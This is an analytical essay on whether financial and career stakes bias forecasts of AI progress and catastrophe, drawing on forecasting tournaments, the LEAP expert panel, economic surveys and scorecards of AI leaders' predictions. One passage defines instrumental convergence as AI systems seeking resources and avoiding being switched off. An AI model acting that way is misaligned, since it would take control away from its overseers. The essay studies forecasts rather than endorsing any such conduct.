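Whether stakes explain any of these results depends first on which stakes the experts had, and no one recorded their shares or grants. Some may have worked for AI companies, but many did not. If the experts are meant to represent insiders, their estimates count against Yampolskiy's argument that developers play down the danger, because they were higher than the superforecasters'. An academic making an anonymous forecast is also unlikely to be exaggerating the danger as marketing, though fear can serve that purpose.

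Studying the danger gives people a more plausible stake in their estimates. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people in AI safety, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, and that the superforecasters had nothing comparable to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This is a fair point about the concerned group, many of whom owed their place in the project to a funder of safety work. But it understates the superforecasters' reasons for not raising their estimates. They have a reputation for calibration to protect, and a rule of predicting "no change" was hard to beat on the 38 resolved questions.

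Rosenberg and colleagues favour differences in worldview as the explanation for the disagreement. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants began with the tendency of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, to fare badly once humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

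The tournament offers some support for this, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general sense that the world is fragile would produce that pattern, while a stake in AI would not. But a career studying existential risk might also produce it, because the field covers all three risks. It would help to know whether the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on subjects they have no attachment to. If they trust such arguments only about AI, their "worldview" starts to look like a justification for a conclusion they already had.

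Financial and career stakes may themselves shape a person's worldview. Someone who has spent ten years among people who share an outlook has friends and job prospects that depend on it, and would sincerely describe that outlook as a worldview. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said that they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people trust their peers to have noticed new evidence, but accept that a wish to fit in could be part of the reason. They also list motivated reasoning among the possible causes of the deadlock between the groups.

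In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the 2022 tournament, some of the same researchers (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argue that the failure to persuade would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing faint clues about the distant future. It would be less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". They point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

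This is very close to the claim that bias is worst where estimates won't be checked, with embarrassment rather than money as the motive. The idea deserves stronger evidence than it has. Strong proponents of AI risk will nearly always have high long-range estimates, because that is more or less what the label means. People whose colleagues are all worried will also overestimate how worried strangers are, whether or not they have a motive to. The explanation also has to account for the near-agreement about the next thousand years, where the risk of embarrassment is lowest.

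### Forecasters with no salary

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts by AI models, which have no financial or career stake in the results. Its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the dashboard that displays them, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts, updated weekly.

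There is some reason to take the models seriously on checkable questions. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. In a contest on questions from that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the margin was well within the range expected by chance.

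At launch, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The models' odds were therefore about 1.6 times the experts' for 2030, 3.1 times for 2050 and 2.7 times for 2100. The models have no money at stake, and their estimates differ from the experts' more for the two distant dates than for 2030, which will arrive soon.

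However, the companies that built the models have a great deal at stake, and they decide what their models learn from and how those models talk about danger. OpenAI built two of the four and Anthropic built the other two. For 2050, the lowest estimate was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the estimate from Anthropic's other model, Fable 5.1, must have been at least 4.5%, three or more times that of Opus 5. If a company's interest determined the answer, its models should agree, so this gap rules out that simple explanation, though not a subtler influence that all four share.

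The models' forecasts are also not independent of human opinion. The models were trained on human writing, much of it by people with stakes of their own, and when they research a question they can retrieve the estimates of the experts they are being compared with. But researchers can put the same question to fresh copies of a model as often as they like, which they can't do with human participants. They could vary whether the copies are told that the forecast will be scored, and whether they are told that it will affect the share price of the company that built them. That would come close to the ideal experiment, although a model may give a convenient answer for quite different reasons than a person would.

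## Surveys that compare AI company staff with other experts

The 2022 tournament compared specialists with generalists, regardless of employer. Surveys that group people by employer come closer to testing whether insiders' stakes affect their forecasts. The largest of these found almost no difference between industry staff and other experts. A smaller survey about economic growth found that economists and AI specialists differ more on forecasts that are harder to check, which is consistent with the gap claim. But both surveys included few people at leading AI companies, and a person's job only roughly indicates what they stand to gain.

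### A panel with 76 industry employees

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute sends panel members five or six forecasting questions roughly every month, pays experts about $167 a survey and offers prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Superforecasters earned half as much as experts per survey but spent about twice as long on each one, a median of 90 minutes compared with 44.

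Most of the questions had dates and written rules for deciding the answer. For example, members forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030, and how much of the country's electricity AI would use.

Murphy and colleagues compared four groups of experts, two at a time, on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The team concludes that the groups largely predict similar futures, and questions the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

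Whether chance could explain getting 32 instead of 20 depends on how closely the comparisons are related. If they were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred tries. But the same people answered many of the questions, and someone who expects fast progress on one probably expects it on others. If the comparisons fell into 68 groups of six, and all six in a group always gave the same result, 32 would be only about one standard deviation above the expected 20, which would not be unusual.

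Of the 408 comparisons, 204 involve industry staff. Even if all of the roughly 12 extra significant results were real and involved industry staff, they would make up only about 6% of those 204 comparisons.

### Differences the panel could have missed

LEAP's comparison of 76 industry employees with 68 economists has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation. It has only about a two in three chance of detecting a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, the size Lin and McNichols found between the recommendations of underwriters' analysts and those of other analysts. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between expert groups have less statistical power than comparisons using the whole panel.

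A gap is harder to detect for the people with the most at stake, because only 20 of the 76 industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If researchers compared those 20 with the 263 experts outside industry, they would detect a gap of 0.39 standard deviations about four times in ten. Even these estimates are too high, because not everyone answered every wave.

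The other industry employees had more varied stakes. Another 21 worked for other leading model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 joined the group by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation. The institute approached companies including Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, and Anduril, a defence company, whose employees have a different stake in AI from someone at Anthropic. Some of the panel's academics may own AI shares or advise AI companies. The published comparisons do not sort people by shareholdings, so employees who own few shares and outsiders who own many would dilute any effect of owning them.

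Industry employees were also the least likely to take part.

| Group | People in the sampling frame | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry employees | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These counts differ from the final group sizes because they are based on how the institute found each person, and some people had changed jobs. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the lab staff who answered more weight, raising their share to 16%. This helps if those who answered think like those who didn't, but not if the people with the most shares or the strongest views chose not to answer. The team did not use these weights when testing for differences between groups.

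Some panel members skip questions because they have inside information, which could distort a comparison between checkable and uncheckable questions. An employee who has seen the next model's test results might decline to forecast its score, and the colleagues who do answer may know no more than an outsider. Nobody needs to skip a question about the year 2100 for this reason. Insiders could therefore look more like everyone else on short-run questions than they really are, which would exaggerate any increase in the gap between the two groups on long-run questions.

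LEAP has asked at least one set of questions for which the answers a shareholder would prefer should be easy to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces a wave about AI research that also covered technology companies' valuations and hiring. If stakes bias forecasts even when someone will check them, employees should overestimate the value of their own companies. Testing this would require more than 20 people from the leading companies and a record of what each of them owned.

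### Disagreement among people with similar jobs

Experts within each group disagree widely, so where they work can explain only part of the disagreement. All the expert groups gave similar forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The next table shows the range of the middle half of all experts' forecasts.

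| Solved by the end of | A quarter of experts gave less than | A quarter gave more than | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 20% | 17 | 8.1 |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 40 | 9.0 |
| 2040 | 30.3% | 80.8% | 50.5 | 9.7 |

This is a useful test because the people and the event are the same in every row, and only the date changes. Between a date about two years away and one 15 years away, disagreement hardly grew in odds ratios but tripled in percentage points, so the result again depends on the unit. The odds ratios are also about as large as the ratio of 8.1 between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction in the 2022 tournament, so experts can evidently disagree that much about a question that someone will check.

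Disagreement did grow with time when experts forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in these forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the differences between people, which made up 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. Everyone had seen a recent figure, and forecasts for 2025 could not stray far from it, so disagreement could grow for later years without any bias.

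Experts and superforecasters did not consistently disagree more about later dates. Their forecasts for self-driving taxis differed slightly less for 2030 than for 2027. Their forecasts for drugs discovered with AI showed no clear difference for 2027 or 2030, but superforecasters expected such drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. This reversed the usual pattern, in which superforecasters expected less progress than experts.

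Some forecasters took stakes into account when judging statements from AI companies. On the Millennium Prize question, many of those who gave high forecasts cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that a team was close to solving one of the problems. A more sceptical forecaster kept their estimate low despite "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

### AGI and catastrophe on the 2026 panel

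In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panel also answered questions about AGI, which are much harder to check. AGI was defined this time as an affordable AI system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

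These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. The overall chance is 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The median expert gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That later date is the one to compare with an employee's unconditional forecast.

The same wave repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Members rated the effect on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. We would expect this if the groups had started from different priors and then watched the same events. If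 stakes had caused the gap, we would have less reason to expect it to narrow, since the events of those months did not remove anyone's stake.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included questions about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. The table adds the medians that experts gave without assuming a speed of progress.

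| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The institute's summaries of these two waves compare experts with superforecasters and the public, but they do not show company staff separately. The figures still help explain how a stake in timelines could affect p(doom). Suppose two people accept the median estimates for 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and for simplicity consider only those two cases. One thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, so their overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The other thinks it has an 80% chance, so their estimate is 8.4%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 2.5, although they agree on how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

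An employee whose shares give them a reason to believe in rapid progress could therefore have a higher p(doom) without wanting to alarm anyone. If the same employee also wants to think of their work as safe, the two influences could cancel out, and their p(doom) would be close to an outsider's. Surveys could separate these influences by comparing employees' and outsiders' estimates of how likely each scenario is and how much risk it carries.

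Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. So they were not generally complacent about AI. Forecasters who wanted to protect their reputations by predicting little change would probably not have given the highest figure.

### Asking the panel to predict the panel

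LEAP settles some of its vaguer questions by polling its members later. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that exactly 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both can answer 23%, although only the first thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible.

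LEAP scores its single-number forecasts by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the results they expect. The first forecaster should therefore answer 23%, but someone with the same beliefs who gave the single most likely result would answer 0%. A forecaster who thought dramatic progress was 51% likely could answer 51% or 100%, depending on which of the two they gave.

According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and its announcement after a blogger called titotal raised the error, and titotal later published a full analysis. The revised wording says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, which is accurate but harder to compare with other people's forecasts.

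The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem, because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree. Their forecasts still depend on who will be on the panel and how they will vote. An employee may think AGI will arrive in 2030 but expect academics to deny it for another ten years, and so give a date of 2040. A poll in 2040 will make these forecasts formally checkable, but some of the voters may have stakes in the answer, such as a scientist who has spent a career arguing that AGI is far away or an employee whose company says it has built it.

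### Forecasts of economic growth

The best survey evidence for the gap claim comes from forecasts about the American economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast economic growth, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

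The table compares economists with AI experts, a group that combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Forecast of annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| 2050, after rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 1.8 |

The two groups agree on the forecast that people can check soonest. They differ most on economic growth if rapid progress happens by 2030, and people may never be able to check that forecast because such progress may not happen. The gap is substantial, since an economy that grows at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows at 5.3% doubles in about 13. AI company staff gave the higher forecast, as we would expect if their stake in AI influenced them. High growth would justify the money that investors have put into AI companies.

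However, the three forecasts also differ in how much they depend on AI. Growth in 2030 depends heavily on the size of the workforce and the business cycle, so two people can disagree strongly about AI and still give the same figure. The forecast for 2050 after rapid progress depends almost entirely on what powerful AI would do to the economy. The gap would therefore grow across the table even if it made no difference whether a forecast could be checked. A better test would compare 2030 with 2050 under the same scenario, or use short-run questions that are mainly about AI. LEAP asked many short-run questions of this kind and found little difference between economists and industry staff.

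Whether the gap is large also depends on how much people disagree within each group. Karger and colleagues report that economists' general forecasts are close together but vary more when the economists assume rapid AI progress. If the gap and the spread within each group both triple, the two groups overlap as much as before. Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. They found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from powerful AI, rather than different speeds of AI progress.

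Economists give good reasons for expecting less growth, including slow adoption, an ageing population and the decades that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took to affect the whole economy. AI specialists know more than economists about what the systems can do, but probably less about why capable machines sometimes go unused. An economist who has spent years studying slow adoption may also have a professional stake in its continuing to matter. The survey can't show which group is closer to the truth, or whether either group would change its forecast if its stake changed.

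The result is even harder to attribute to employees' shares because the group pools 27 company employees with about 25 policy researchers. If only the employees expected 5.3%, financial stakes would be a plausible explanation. If the policy researchers expected at least as much, a more likely explanation would be that people who believe AI will transform the economy choose to work on it, or that working on it convinces them. Both groups also benefit professionally when people think AI is important.

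Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations, some of them duplicates, to AI company staff, and only 27 employees ended up in the sample, roughly 1% of the number of invitations. About four in five invitations went to staff at companies chosen for how much money they had raised, and some of those companies build products on top of AI models instead of developing the most advanced ones. In a group this small, a few unusually optimistic employees could move the median.

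### Who answers and who pays

Surveys of AI experts often have low response rates. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earlier ones invited authors from leading computer science conferences and did not adjust the results for who replied. They cite a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which specialists in the theory of AI were more likely both to reply and to worry about its effects. That could have raised the survey's risk estimates even if no one exaggerated.

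The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of these surveys. Respondents to the survey it published in 2018 had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the researchers who didn't reply, and such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers. Its headline results combine academics and company staff, so they are little help in judging whether the two groups differ.

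Critics of the AI Impacts surveys point out that the group receives money from donors who worry about AI risk. A funder can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they emphasise, even if it never handles the data. Other surveys have the same problem, since Coefficient Giving helped to fund LEAP and paid for the economic survey. But both found expectations less dramatic than those of many people who worry about AI, which counts against the idea that Coefficient Giving simply pays for alarming results.

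People close to such funders may be more likely to reply. In LEAP, 28% of respondents had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues defined ties broadly, including anyone whose employer had received funding from the movement and anyone who worked on AI safety. When they reduced the weight of these respondents to 12% of the sample, the main results barely changed.

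That is reassuring about forecasts of self-driving cars and electricity, but less so about catastrophe, where people with these ties may differ more from everyone else. Suppose all the people with ties gave estimates above the panel's median. If they made up 28% of the panel, its median would be the 69th percentile of everyone else's estimates, and if they made up 12%, it would be the 57th. If everyone else's estimates ranged from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates at those two percentiles could be quite different.

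Differences in knowledge may also be mistaken for differences in stakes. Only 21% of the 111 participants in the 2025 survey on why experts disagree about p(doom) had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such ideas. They might be unworried because they haven't met the arguments, or they might have ignored them because they saw no reason to worry. People who work on commercial products have little professional reason to read about instrumental convergence, so their careers could affect their p(doom) through what they read, without making them reason badly.

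### Open questions, lists and probabilities

Survey answers also depend on the type of question. An open question, such as "What worries you about AI?", shows what comes to mind first, while a request for a probability makes people consider an event they might not have mentioned. Someone who thinks AI has a 60% chance of seriously damaging elections and a 5% chance of causing extinction might answer the open question by writing only about elections. A reader could conclude that this person dismisses extinction, even though 5% is a very high probability of everyone dying.

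O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers about their opinions on the future but did not ask for probabilities, as Murphy and colleagues note. The results therefore can't be converted into a typical p(doom), and if few respondents to such a survey expressed concern about extinction, that would not contradict a median of 5% in an AI Impacts survey. Stakes could also affect the two kinds of answer differently. An employee who would rather not think about extinction can leave it out of an open answer without denying the risk, but has to choose a number when asked for a probability.

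Giving people a list makes every item on it seem worth considering. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can take account of the group's earlier answers. The study had 272 experts rate 24 risks. Noetel, one of the researchers, reports that the experts judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 24 would be less than 0.95^24, or 29%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70%. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower. But few people would give 70% if asked directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

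These results also can't be compared with LEAP's much less alarming estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, because LEAP counts only a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and people can call much smaller disasters catastrophic. An insider answering one survey and an academic answering the other could therefore appear to disagree widely even if their beliefs were identical.

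Experts in the Delphi study also assigned responsibility for dealing with these risks, giving the most to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It would be useful to compare employees with the other experts on this question, because it is clear which answer suits a developer. If employees agreed with the others about the size of the risks but placed more of the responsibility on governments or users, the difference would be hard to explain by their knowledge of the technology.

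The wording of a probability question can affect the answer more than the respondent's employer does. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. AI Impacts also asked about human extinction from advances in AI, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked specifically about extinction because people had failed to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

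To measure the effect of stakes, researchers have to ask employees and outsiders exactly the same questions, and they should word each question in more than one way. If a change in wording shifts both groups' answers equally, the gap between the groups is still informative. If it shifts only one group's answers, part of the gap comes from how that group reads the question.

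## Public predictions by company leaders and how they turned out

Surveys have reached only a few dozen employees of the leading AI companies, but the companies' leaders make public forecasts, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Few people gain more than these leaders when others believe that powerful AI is near. So far, the events they predicted by a given date have happened late or not at all. Most other forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred, and were often wrong by a wider margin, so it is hard to treat the leaders' record as clear evidence of bias.

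### Predictions with a date attached

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in 2025, it compared the panel's forecasts with statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Tesla, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The table adds two claims from Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a scathing anonymous scorecard. It also adds a third claim, which many panel members cited in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the report on the panel's second survey.

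| Leader and date | Prediction | Nearest panel forecast from 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI "next year" | None | Missed | Clear date, no definition |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI "increasingly" likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | None | Missed | Clear date, no test |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and mathematicians solve a Millennium Prize problem within 18 months | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Missed; OpenAI solved one about two months later | High |
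| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | None | Missed for code in general | Clear number, unclear whose code |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" in 2030 | Open until the end of 2027 | Low |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "probably" before January 2029 | As above | Open | Low |
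| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | White-collar jobs grow 2% by 2030 | Open until May 2030 | Clear number, but "could" |
| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs by about 2030 | As above | Open | High |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI "maybe" in five to ten years | 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" in 2030 | Open until 2035 | Medium |

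None of the four predictions whose deadlines have passed came true on time. The most important predictions are still open, and several may never be clearly right or wrong. If unemployment stays low until 2030, Amodei can fairly reply that it *could* have risen. Musk is unusual in having given a probability, about 100%, that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, but nobody has defined what would count as exceeding it.

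Altman has also said that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" will appear "pretty soon", but he gave no deadline. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a much stricter question, which was when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and 5% by the end of 2027. Altman and the panel could both be right, since a ten-person company could reach $1 billion years before three five-person companies reach $10 billion.

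Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts implied much slower change than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders' unresolved predictions can't yet show which side was closer, but results on narrower questions have started to.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

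Todd drew many of the questions from the expert panel, of which Todd is a member.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
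| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

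The scoring also covered Todd's own forecasts, and Todd had a stake in the result. In March 2025 Todd had published an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics had accused it of uncritically accepting the hype of AI company leaders. A finding that the leaders were nearly right therefore helps Todd's reputation. Todd does report the misses, including a 7% estimate for the mathematics question, and all of them underestimated progress. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the stated range of uncertainty and two were much too slow.

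The choice of questions matters more. Test scores and AI company revenue both rose extremely fast in these 18 months. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or the wider economy by now, and there hasn't been one. A scorer who gave more weight to employment and the wider economy would have rated the cautious forecasters higher and perhaps Amodei and Musk lower, although the deadlines for their predictions about jobs are still years away.

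Small tests can also make a miss look bigger than it was. In the panel's late-2025 survey, the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, four years earlier than expected. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five when the experts expected about two in 2026.

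Scoring the leaders takes the most interpretation because they did not answer the panel's questions, so someone has to decide what a remark in an interview meant and when it came true. The rule that reads "six months" as six to 18 months is also generous, since it allows a leader to be wrong by a factor of three. The same factor would stretch Altman's forecast of AGI within four years to as late as 2037. A threefold error is a short delay for a forecast of a few months, but over a decade it would remove most of the difference between the leaders and the more cautious experts.

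"Almost everyone" is too strong, because some people who were not company leaders made short-run forecasts that were just as accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research group Epoch AI compared survey respondents' predictions of AI's scores on several tests at the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was fairly close on most of the other tests but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

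Some forecasters outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75%, at which a step that the scenario expects to take a year takes 16 months. That error is well within the range Todd allows the company leaders.

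### How a scorecard arrives at one in five

The leaders did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted one as a hit. The four misses were Amodei's prediction about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and a 2016 prediction about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The hit was Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

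With five settled claims, each verdict changes the score by 20 percentage points. The AI Forecast Ledger's list also changes. It had 12 forecasts in August 2026, with one rated "on track", and 11 three weeks later, with three rated "on track".

The compilers of Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* look for the most attention-getting predictions, which mostly say that something will happen soon. They seldom include forecasts that little will change. For example, they left out the researchers' median forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve such problems, and the critic Gary Marcus dismissed that prediction in 2025 as "pure fantasy". The researchers' median and Marcus's dismissal would now count as misses, and Schmidt's prediction would count as a hit. But the list does include another of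 Schmidt's forecasts, that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, so his record looks good or bad depending on which forecast is chosen.

Scoring predictions only as hits or misses also ignores how far off they were. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Their prediction would get the same score as one that came true two months late.

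A prediction's grade can also depend on how the grader interprets it. Hinton said that within five years AI would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger graded this by counting American radiologists, whose number rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is a reasonable test of the advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do. The grade for Amodei's claim about code also depends on interpretation. Keenable cites later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies, so the prediction clearly missed if he meant companies in general. But he may have meant the most advanced AI developers, and the estimates are weaker evidence about them.

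The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so no leader can do well on it. The investor behind the annual State of AI Report uses a sounder method, publishing a set of predictions each year and later grading all of them. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 57% if partial hits get half credit. The investor does the grading and has a stake in looking like a good forecaster, but chose the predictions before knowing the results. No one has kept a similar record for Amodei, Altman, Musk or Hassabis, so every verdict on their predictions depends on which remarks the scorer remembered.

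### The Millennium Prize problem

One event allows a closer comparison because the panel, the public and several leaders had all commented on it beforehand. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave almost exactly the same chance. On 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the six remaining problems. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite values ("blow up"), and a computer has checked the proof.

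The panel's question is less certain to resolve as "yes". The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, must accept the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. For the only prize awarded so far, the wait was over seven years. A panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI made an original and important contribution that probably could not have been made without it.

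These rules make a "yes" for 2027 impossible and leave 2030 in doubt, which greatly affects forecasters' scores. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

| Forecast | Score if the September 2026 proof counts | Score if the prize comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
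| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

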